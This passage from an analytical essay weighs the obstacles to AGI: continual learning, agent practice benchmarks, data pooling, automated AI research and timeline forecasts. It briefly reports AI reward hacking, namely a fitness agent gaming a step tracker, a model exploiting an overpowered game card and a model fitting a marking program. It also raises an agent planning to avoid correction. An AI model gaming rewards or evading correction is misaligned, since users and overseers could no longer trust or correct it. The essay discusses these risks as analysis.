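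Sutton rejects this in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He says prior knowledge has to be about something one can check, whereas a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He also thinks researchers who start with human knowledge tend to become locked into it, and that methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs. When Patel raised the Olympiad results, Sutton answered that mathematics is different because one can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

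Patel is more convincing than Sutton about starting points. Even AlphaProof started with human proofs, and the mathematical results of 2026 came from systems built on language models. But Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world still matters, because those results are weak evidence about whether the same approach will work where each attempt takes weeks. A stronger test may come from Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to scale up RL with no pre-training and no human data, according to investor Sequoia Capital's announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

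Another objection concerns the rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask an agent to improve their fitness, and the system would reward it based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* agrees that powerful AI will learn by RL, but notes that this agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton would use the user's feedback to correct bad rewards. The paper replies that this works only while people can notice the problem and intervene, and that a sufficiently capable agent would plan ways to avoid being corrected. Learning from measured consequences can therefore free a model from an expert's mistaken opinions, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns what people wanted.

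Experience in the physical world is also slow to gather, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. A new drug still needs trials, and an agent that thinks faster still has to wait for the patients to recover.

### The obstacles this condition explains

Much of the difficulty of learning from video comes from having to use data that someone else chose. A model can't see the commands behind a recorded action or try a different one. But this doesn't explain why video models are so bad at predicting whether a box will fall off a table, since film clearly shows the outcome of many such events.

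It also explains part of the shortage of human examples, because practice can replace many recordings, but only where someone or something can judge the results.

The connection with data inefficiency is weaker. Choosing what to test can save a lot of data. If a machine fails above some setting between 1 and 1,000, a learner that picks the settings can find the limit in ten tests by halving the range each time, while one that is given results for random settings needs about 1,500 results on average to be certain. But AlphaStar chose its own moves and still needed far more practice than a person, so freedom to choose can't be what makes people efficient.

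Learning from data someone else collected causes poor generalisation only when success depends on knowing the effects of actions and the data doesn't reveal them. That may be common in business or medicine, but it can't explain why an image model fails to recognise an upside-down folding chair. The limit on computing power doesn't depend on who chose the data, and learning from experience would probably make it more pressing, because the model has to use computing power to generate every attempt.

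## Whether learning after deployment would remove the obstacles

A released model can choose its own data and run its own experiments, but it can't learn permanently from the results while its weights stay fixed. Matrice's complaint was largely about this limit, which developers have reasons for accepting.

### Why developers stop training a released model

When a network trains on something new, it often loses old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of learning at work, traces its discovery to 1989. Forgetting happens because a network's skills share the same weights. For example, suppose a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and training settles on w₁ = w₂ = 1. Its second task is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Since w₂ has no effect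 on that output, training changes only w₁, to 3. The network now gets the second task right but outputs 4 on the first.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have handled both tasks, and training on the two together would have produced them. Mixing old examples into new training, known as replay, is therefore one of the main remedies, though the developer has to keep the old data and use more compute to train on it again. Some other methods discourage changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on, and others leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

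A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of the 1,000 classes of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The network started each task with the weights it had after the last one. It classified 89% of test images correctly on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as many as a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, but more and more of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer adjust them. Resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units at each step kept the network learning. It is unclear how much the problem would affect a frontier model, because these networks were small and began from random weights, and developers already put language models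 through several stages of training without obvious trouble.

Even a developer who had solved both problems might not want a separate model for every user. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, so a million personal versions would take up a million terabytes. An add-on a thousandth the size of the model would need only a gigabyte per user. But serving a model is cheap partly because one copy of the weights can handle many customers' requests at once, and personal weights reduce that saving. Testing would also be harder. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that a model learning in use could gain dangerous abilities after its developer had finished checking for them.

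### What developers use instead

The simplest substitute is to leave everything in the model's input. As the model writes each token, it can draw on any earlier part of the input, including its failed attempts and the feedback on them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much this helps on six kinds of work, such as forecasting sales and searching a database whose columns have obscure names. They ran each system with and without its history and calculated

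gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history did best, making 25.4% of the possible improvement. Special memory software didn't help much. With GPT-5.4, the best memory program gained about 20%, the same as the plain history, while another gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Models often kept relying on early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. These models were from spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

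An input has a maximum length, though, and agents usually have to summarise it when it fills up. Written memory gets round this limit by having the model keep notes or instructions in files, which software adds to later inputs. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields and let them write reusable instructions after getting feedback. Scores improved in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The largest gain was for GPT-5.3-Codex in healthcare, where its score rose from 38% to 62%. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, its accuracy rose from 32% to 86%. A jump that large suggests the model was partly learning what form of answer the marking program would accept.

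The written instructions added little to the history. Guan and colleagues compared the methods in three fields, where two models averaged 57% with either the instructions or the history and 47% with neither. Notes can also preserve a mistake. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a memory program added a rule against trying many others, including one that would have worked.

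A 2025 blog post, *Continual Learning*, distinguishes between storing experience and learning from it. A household robot with good notes could remember which plants it watered last week. To become a better gardener, it would also have to use what happened to those plants when caring for a different one.

Another substitute, test-time training, does change the weights, but only during a task. It needs exercises with known answers, which a program can make from the task itself. In 2024 Akyürek and colleagues applied this to ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle comes with a few worked examples. Their program hid one example, trained the model to predict it from the others, and repeated this for each example and for rotated and recoloured versions. The extra training raised accuracy as much as sixfold, and a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of puzzles. The program discarded the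 new weights before the next puzzle, so nothing the model learned from one puzzle carried over to the next. Asawa and colleagues did not include such methods in their comparison.

Developers can also collect experience from many customers and train the next version of the model on it. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described doing this several times a day for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward depended on whether people accepted the suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This is learning from use, but under ideal conditions, because the editor received hundreds of millions of requests a day and the company could tell within seconds whether a suggestion had been accepted. A model that drafts merger contracts would receive far fewer requests, and its developers would wait much longer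 to find out whether a draft was good.

### Whether agents improve with practice

Until recently there was very little evidence that agents could get better at a complicated new task by practising it. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. This part takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models could take notes, and only their last few games counted. In July 2026, none had improved over 30 games. They tried few of the available decks and kept taking avoidable damage. A strategy guide by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, so they had trouble using good strategies as well as discovering them. A more detailed guide later helped more.

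By October the results had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in one version of the test Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after eight practice games than when its first two games counted. Other frontier models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average scored above the median of the 13 people who completed the same exercise, and have occasionally matched the best of them. GPT-6 Astra initially got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too.

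*Continual Learning* argued that nobody could forecast when AI would be able to learn after deployment because there was no measurable progress to extrapolate. There is some now, but a few months of results on one game give forecasters little to extrapolate from.

Li and colleagues compared agents with college students on 20 short text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding software, improved by 27 points out of 100 between its early and late attempts, while the best student at each game improved by 22. The best students peaked slightly higher, at 84 compared with 82. But each was the best of 21 to 30 people, while the agent's score was an average over repeated runs. The average student scored well below the best agents.

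Some agents had learned less than their scores suggested. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layout between attempts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, while Opus 5 improved only about 14% more slowly. In some games, weaker agents had remembered which menu position won instead of why it won.

People still have an advantage on problems that take days. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured this with Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points means odds of winning of 10^(d/400) to 1. Suppose one system makes n separate attempts at a problem, with no memory of earlier ones, and an identical system makes m. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the odds that the winner is among the n attempts are n to m. The first system's lead is therefore

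400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts raises an agent's rating by 400 points even if it learns nothing. An agent that learns while working on a single solution should therefore gain more than 400 points from ten times as many tokens. Several of the four agents tested did so at first, but by 100 million tokens they were all gaining less. On one packing problem, splitting the tokens between three fresh sessions scored 264 points higher than using them in a single long session, enough to win about 82% of the time. In a long programming contest, agents levelled off within about a day, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. The study's agents predate GPT-6 Astra.

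Experience can also make an agent faster without making its final work much better. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their history were 24 points ahead of agents that started each problem afresh, but at the deadline they were only 1.2 points ahead. Part of the early lead arose because agents scored zero until they submitted something that worked, and agents with experience did this sooner.

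*Continual Learning Exam* uses the most realistic work, with 120 sequences of five assignments each in jobs such as chip testing and accounting. The best agent passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each one once. This score shows that the work was hard but not how much the agent learned, because the researchers didn't run the same agent with its memory wiped between sequences.

A person learning a job usually improves for months, and sometimes for much longer. In a 1959 study, Crossman found that cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years, over some three million cigars. Tests of agents last a few days at most, or a few hundred tasks. The best agents now seem to learn about as well as ordinary people over a handful of games, but nobody has shown that agents can keep improving for years by using notes and long inputs.

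### What would change if models kept learning

Suppose a model could keep learning from its own work for as long as it was in use, without forgetting anything, but still needed as much data for each new skill as models need now. If Matrice was right, every obstacle on Bouchard's list except video should disappear.

The limit on computing power would remain. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so a model that learned from everything it handled would need more chips. Developers might offset some of the extra computation by training new models from scratch less often.

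Learning after deployment would make video only somewhat easier to learn from. A robot that kept learning could find out which of its movements caused what it saw, but more learning of the same kind might not make video models any better at predicting whether a box will fall.

The shortage of human examples would shrink much more. A model working in a law firm or a factory would have access to private documents and procedures that no developer could buy, and employees would correct its mistakes. It would still be hard to learn skills like psychotherapy, where the model couldn't determine which of its attempts had worked, and procedures that workers have carried out only a few times.

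Learning after deployment would make poor generalisation less noticeable, because recurring problems would become familiar. The first attempt at each problem would still go as badly as before, however, and some important problems come up only once. Fixed weights seem to cause some of the difficulty, since training during the task helped so much on ARC-AGI-1. But GPT-6 Astra discovered the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than ARC Prize's human baseline without changing its weights, so learning from the input can often replace weight updates.

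### How far copies can share what they learn

This scenario assumes that the system would still need too much data, and Bouchard's reply to Matrice centres on that point. Bouchard argued that a system that kept learning, but more than 2,500 times as slowly as a person, still couldn't be an AGI. If a person needs 500 hours to learn a job, that system would need more than 1.25 million hours, or about 143 years without a break.

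But a company can run many copies of a model and combine what they learn. A commenter on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that a system could need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a job faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be out collecting it. If a person needs h hours, the system needs R times as much experience, and n copies share everything they learn, the time required is

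T = R × h / n

At Bouchard's ratio of 2,500, 10,000 copies could learn the 500-hour job in 125 hours, or just over five days. Patel describes a way this might work, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested. Specialised agents would do different jobs and send back what they learned, and the developer would periodically train a central model on all of it.

The formula assumes that every copy learns something new and useful to the rest. Patel expects diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to see much that the others have missed. In addition, much of what people learn at work applies only to that workplace. Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for this would be easy. But the model would have to suit how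 that particular laboratory prepares its slides, and someone would have to repeat the training for the laboratory's next small task.

If only 20 copies can practise a skill, Bouchard's learner needs about seven years of continuous work. Firms may also refuse to let a developer share what a model learned from their private data. If it takes a year to find out whether a decision was right, using more copies doesn't shorten the wait. Some skills can't be practised in parallel at all. The commenter's example is winning a war, because 1,000 copies can't each be sent to fight a different one.

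Pooling is therefore a good answer to Bouchard for jobs that thousands of people do in much the same way, especially when results come quickly, but a poor one for rare or local skills, which many ordinary jobs include. Patel also thinks developers' heavy spending on teaching models particular programs in advance suggests that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if models could learn on the job, teaching all of them to use a spreadsheet once would be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

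### Matrice's claim, obstacle by obstacle

The table separates the two conditions in Matrice's claim. The shares are rough judgements, because no experiment has measured them.

| Obstacle | Share explained by data the learner did not choose | Share explained by unchanging weights | What is left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | None | None | All of it | Chips and money are limited however a model learns, and learning in use needs more of both |
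| Learning from video | Some | Little | Predicting which of two familiar outcomes will happen | 62 hours of robot data made V-JEPA 2's video training useful for simple tasks, but video models mostly failed the Flip Test |
| Few human examples | Some, and most where a program can score attempts | Some | Skills with few cases or no reliable way to judge results | RL can replace many demonstrations; experience helped in 14 of 15 cases in the test by Guan and colleagues |
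| Need for too much data | Little | Little | Most of it, though copies can share the burden in common jobs | AlphaStar chose its own moves and updated its weights throughout training, yet needed far more practice than a person |
| Poor generalisation | Some | Some | First attempts at unfamiliar problems | A network that only watched another play Atari games played much worse; test-time training helped on ARC-AGI-1 |

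AlphaStar is the clearest counterexample to Matrice's claim, because it was free of both conditions during self-play.

The claim does hold for most of the list if continual learning includes adapting from very little data, as it does in Matrice's wider definition. But that definition makes the claim nearly circular, because it assumes that the model can already learn from little data. Developers would have to find a way for models to learn more efficiently as well as a way for them to keep learning, and it isn't obvious that either discovery would lead to the other.

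## Whether the obstacles can be worked around

Developers may not have to match human learning before AI can do most human work. They could accept the inefficiency and train models in advance on nearly everything people do, or have AI find a better learning algorithm.

### Training for every job in advance

Dwarkesh Patel regards the data gap as enormous, but he also gives the best reason to think it may not matter commercially. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, before becoming competent would not be worth training, because they would spend most of their working life in education and could then work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a model on all that code in months and then use the same weights in billions of sessions.

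If training a skill costs C and customers use it n times, each use has to bring in C/n on top of the running costs. Suppose the expert data for one skill costs $3 million. Over 10 million uses, that is 30 cents a use, which is trivial for drafting a standard contract, but over 200 uses it is $15,000 a use, which few customers would pay. Inefficient training therefore makes sense for common tasks, and Patel takes AI companies' fast-growing revenue as a sign that common tasks are very valuable.

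Nobody has measured what share of work consists of tasks that developers could prepare a model for. Patel points out that the share depends more on the jobs than on AI. He gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of jobs so predictable that older technology took them over. But software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data, and Patel would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026.

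Most of the evidence comes from programming, where models have had the most preparation. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The share is probably much higher now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

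Tests of agents tend to leave out the parts of a job that are hardest to prepare for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and results above 16 hours are unreliable. Real work is messier. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether success is hard to recognise. Messiness hindered models more than people, but models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones. This suggests that models will be able to do messy work, but later than neat work.

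If AI does a share s of a job instantly and a person does the rest, that person can get through 1/(1 − s) times as much work. That is 1.25 times as much when s is 20%, 5 times at 80% and 20 times at 95%, but the job still needs a person. Patel's bet on software engineers is therefore compatible with AI writing nearly all their code, as long as people want much more software once it is cheap. Preparing models for common tasks could have much of AGI's economic effect without producing an AGI, which would also have to do the last 5%.

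### Recording people at work

For jobs that have left few records, Forethought suggests making new ones. In each occupation, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras on their heads for four months. That gives

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience, or about 670,000 hours if a working year is 2,000 hours. If a person can learn the job in 500 hours, the recordings contain over 1,300 times as much experience as that person needed. A learner that needs 2,500 times as much as a person, Bouchard's figure for AlphaStar, would need about 1,900 people instead of 1,000. Recording a common occupation thus seems feasible even for a very inefficient learner, provided that watching someone else is as useful as practising, which it often isn't.

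Recording a thousand people helps capture rare events, since something that happens to each worker once in ten years would turn up about 33 times. But it doesn't help with events that happen only at certain times of year. If the cameras run from May to August, they won't record accountants closing the books in December. The recordings also end before anyone knows whether a new employee was a good choice. For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects the AI to shadow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

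The figure of 300 years assumes that the whole world cooperates. At present, companies that sell AI to other businesses win customers by promising never to train on their data, because that data often gives a business its advantage, and an AI trained on it could end up working for competitors. Forethought suggests two ways around this. The AI company could pay more than the firm ever expected to earn, perhaps in its own shares, since the data is worth more across the whole economy than inside one firm. Or it could train a separate model that works only for that firm, which protects the firm's advantage but gives up the benefit of pooling data.

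Both kinds of deal can fail. Executives may want to go on running their own business, or hold out for a better price. Firms may not trust the AI company to keep its promise, and employees may refuse to train their replacements. The law may also restrict the use of customers' data, although Forethought doubts that this will be much of an obstacle. Forethought mainly argues that competition will overcome this resistance, because once one firm in an industry has adopted AI, the others will soon have to follow. That is a good argument for logistics or software, but a much weaker one for courts, state schools or public hospitals.

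Reed (2026) notes in a footnote to *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI company could also avoid negotiating by building its own factories and paying its workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This would be expensive and slow, and the recordings could become outdated because jobs change as AI takes over parts of them.

### Having AI find a better learning algorithm

Forethought expects AI to become good enough at AI research to start a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. One product would be a learning algorithm at least about as efficient as a person, which could master a job from a few months of messy data. Forethought therefore doesn't expect developers to record every occupation for today's inefficient models.

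Forethought argues that the algorithm could work in many fields even if AI developed it on digital tasks inside a data centre. Trained models transfer poorly from one field to another, but the procedure that trains them can transfer well. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can train a network to master either game. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah, yet people use it to study string theory.

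An AI company could also test whether a method transfers to new kinds of task, which evolution never did. It could develop methods on programming and mathematics, try them on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and awkward government computer systems, and keep only those that worked on all of them. Forethought argues that a method that works on such different digital tasks will probably work on physical ones too.

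Forethought's argument requires learning efficiency to transfer between fields, but most of the examples show only that an algorithm can learn in a new field at all. Transformers can control robots, for instance, but they need far more practice than a person does. Human learning is a better example, since people pick up new subjects quickly. But people also invented writing, algebra and chess, and kept the versions that human brains could learn, so their speed may partly reflect how well these subjects suit them.

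Forethought is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever become as efficient as a person's learning. It is more hopeful that a model could learn efficiently from its input, if its notes to itself could be internal representations instead of words. A model could also generate synthetic examples from each real one, so that fewer real examples are needed, and automated researchers could search for entirely new methods.

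Data efficiency suits automated research because a program can score it, as in the BabyLM contest, where an autonomous system has already produced a leading entry. But a model that scores well there won't necessarily learn a new job faster, so the research that is easiest to automate may not address the part of the problem that matters.

### The paradigm tax

Forethought expects the intelligence explosion to begin roughly when a company's AI systems could make as much research progress without people as its researchers could without AI. At that point the AI will be faster and more knowledgeable than people but still worse at learning from little data. It will understand transformers well because it has trained on millions of human-written tutorials, blog posts and programs involving them.

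When the AI invents something better, no such library will exist. The AI could write a paper about its invention, but an inefficient learner would learn very little from one paper. To master the new technique, the AI would have to generate many varied examples, and training on a model's own output often works less well than training on human writing. Forethought calls this burden the paradigm tax. It might even push the AI back below the level of human researchers for a time.

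Forethought argues that the tax will slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and 5⅓ months without the tax, each two thirds as long as the one before. If the tax makes each advance take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the tax compounds, multiplying the first time by 1.5, the second by 1.5² and the third by 1.5³, each advance takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

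So the conclusion depends on the tax staying roughly constant or falling. The tax could rise, because each new technique would build on others that no person has written about. Forethought expects it to fall, because an AI that can learn one undocumented technique from a few examples can learn the next one the same way. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion. It is more worried about computing power, because some improvements help only in larger training runs, and it accepts that a shortage of chips could plausibly prevent the explosion.

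### The case for practice

Reed doubts that a data centre cut off from the economy can produce an AI that is good at everything. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

1. People and models become good at what they practise. Companies that build practice environments report that an engineer may spend a week on an environment to fix a single weakness.
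2. For most tasks, the available text describes the work but doesn't record it. Claude can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion without playing it well. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.
3. Efficiency can't help when there is no data to be efficient with.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. An AI that has never run a restaurant can't tell whether its simulated restaurant is realistic, and what customers will pay for a new dish is not a fact that anyone can look up before they have tried it.
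5. Researchers can't choose between two algorithms for learning on the job unless they have a realistic range of jobs to test them on.

Reed supports the fourth point with evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The score has improved faster than the work, even in software, where automatic scoring is most reliable.

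The third point is weaker. An efficient learner could start with no data about a job and collect what it needed in its first weeks at work, as new employees do. Reed answers with the fifth point, that nobody could build such a learner in isolation. But AI companies can test a learning algorithm on their own research, and Reed accepts that they can also use their own programming and some of their own legal and marketing work as practice. Human evolution partly supports each side. It produced a general learner without any mathematics to test it on, but it did so in a varied world with real consequences.

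Learning efficiently also can't shorten the wait for results, but people have to wait just as long, and an AGI only has to match people, whereas Reed is arguing about superintelligence. Reed and Forethought agree that AI will need data from real jobs. They disagree about whether AI can learn to use that data efficiently before it has much of it.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. Scores on Anthropic's version of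 Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Staff reported much larger gains. Those using Anthropic's best unreleased model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they were working faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people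 find such questions hard to answer accurately.

The trial is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models do speed programmers up, though it is hard to measure by how much. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a useful measure.

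A twelvefold gain for employees can also be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If half the time behind each advance goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments, making people 12 times as productive speeds up progress by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

In that case even infinitely productive researchers would only double the pace, leaving little further acceleration. METR saw no sign that chips or data would be a significant bottleneck of this kind in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

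The acceleration may also be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, according to a METR warning reported in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, to which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed faster progress on three of four measures. They can't be the whole explanation here, because METR's baseline period already included their first year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

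So far AI has mostly helped researchers, not replaced them. METR found that by March 2026 entrants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible had set 77 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. AI agents shared the credit for four of them. None of the four introduced an original idea, though one agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. Most of the recent human records were no deeper, so METR did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. The agents are also much older than the models behind Anthropic's acceleration.

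### Forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of how long advanced AI will take to arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This means an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would easily count as an AGI on most definitions.

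Their main reason was the size of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone has made it

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. The group's model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even with the settings of its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same sum gives 1.2 and 2.6, so the surprise could be either much smaller or much greater.

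The group then extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's research taste, which gave a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and using its employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. Adding an estimate for May 2026 made the median later.

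The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on about a year of data from one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because small errors in an accelerating trend can change the predicted date a lot.

The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions within a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had just pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034 because progress had been slower than expected. It also quoted Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who disagreed with the group's timeline. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly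 changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

| Forecast by | Made in | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | November 2025 | AGI | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| AI experts and experienced forecasters, according to Bouchard | November 2025 | AGI | Median after 2045 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
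| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

Bouchard's forecast is by far the most extreme. A footnote to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives AGI less than a 1 in 5,000 chance before the end of 2034. Bouchard rejected the idea that AI could speed up its own development, arguing that research changes constantly and that a system that can't adapt using little data can't do research as a person does. That argument may still hold for fully automated research, but AI doesn't have to do research as a person does to speed it up.

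A probability that low also requires extreme confidence in the argument behind it. If the chance of AGI by 2032 is even 10% should the argument be wrong, a total below 1 in 1,000 requires being more than 99% sure that the argument is right. One part of it, the claim that language models can't produce novel ideas, has already turned out to be wrong. The expert medians after 2045 are a more reasonable sceptical position, since they allow for the remaining research being hard without ruling out that it will be quick. But experts gave those dates before AI had proved any of the major theorems of 2026, and before anyone had measured how much it was speeding up a leading developer's research.
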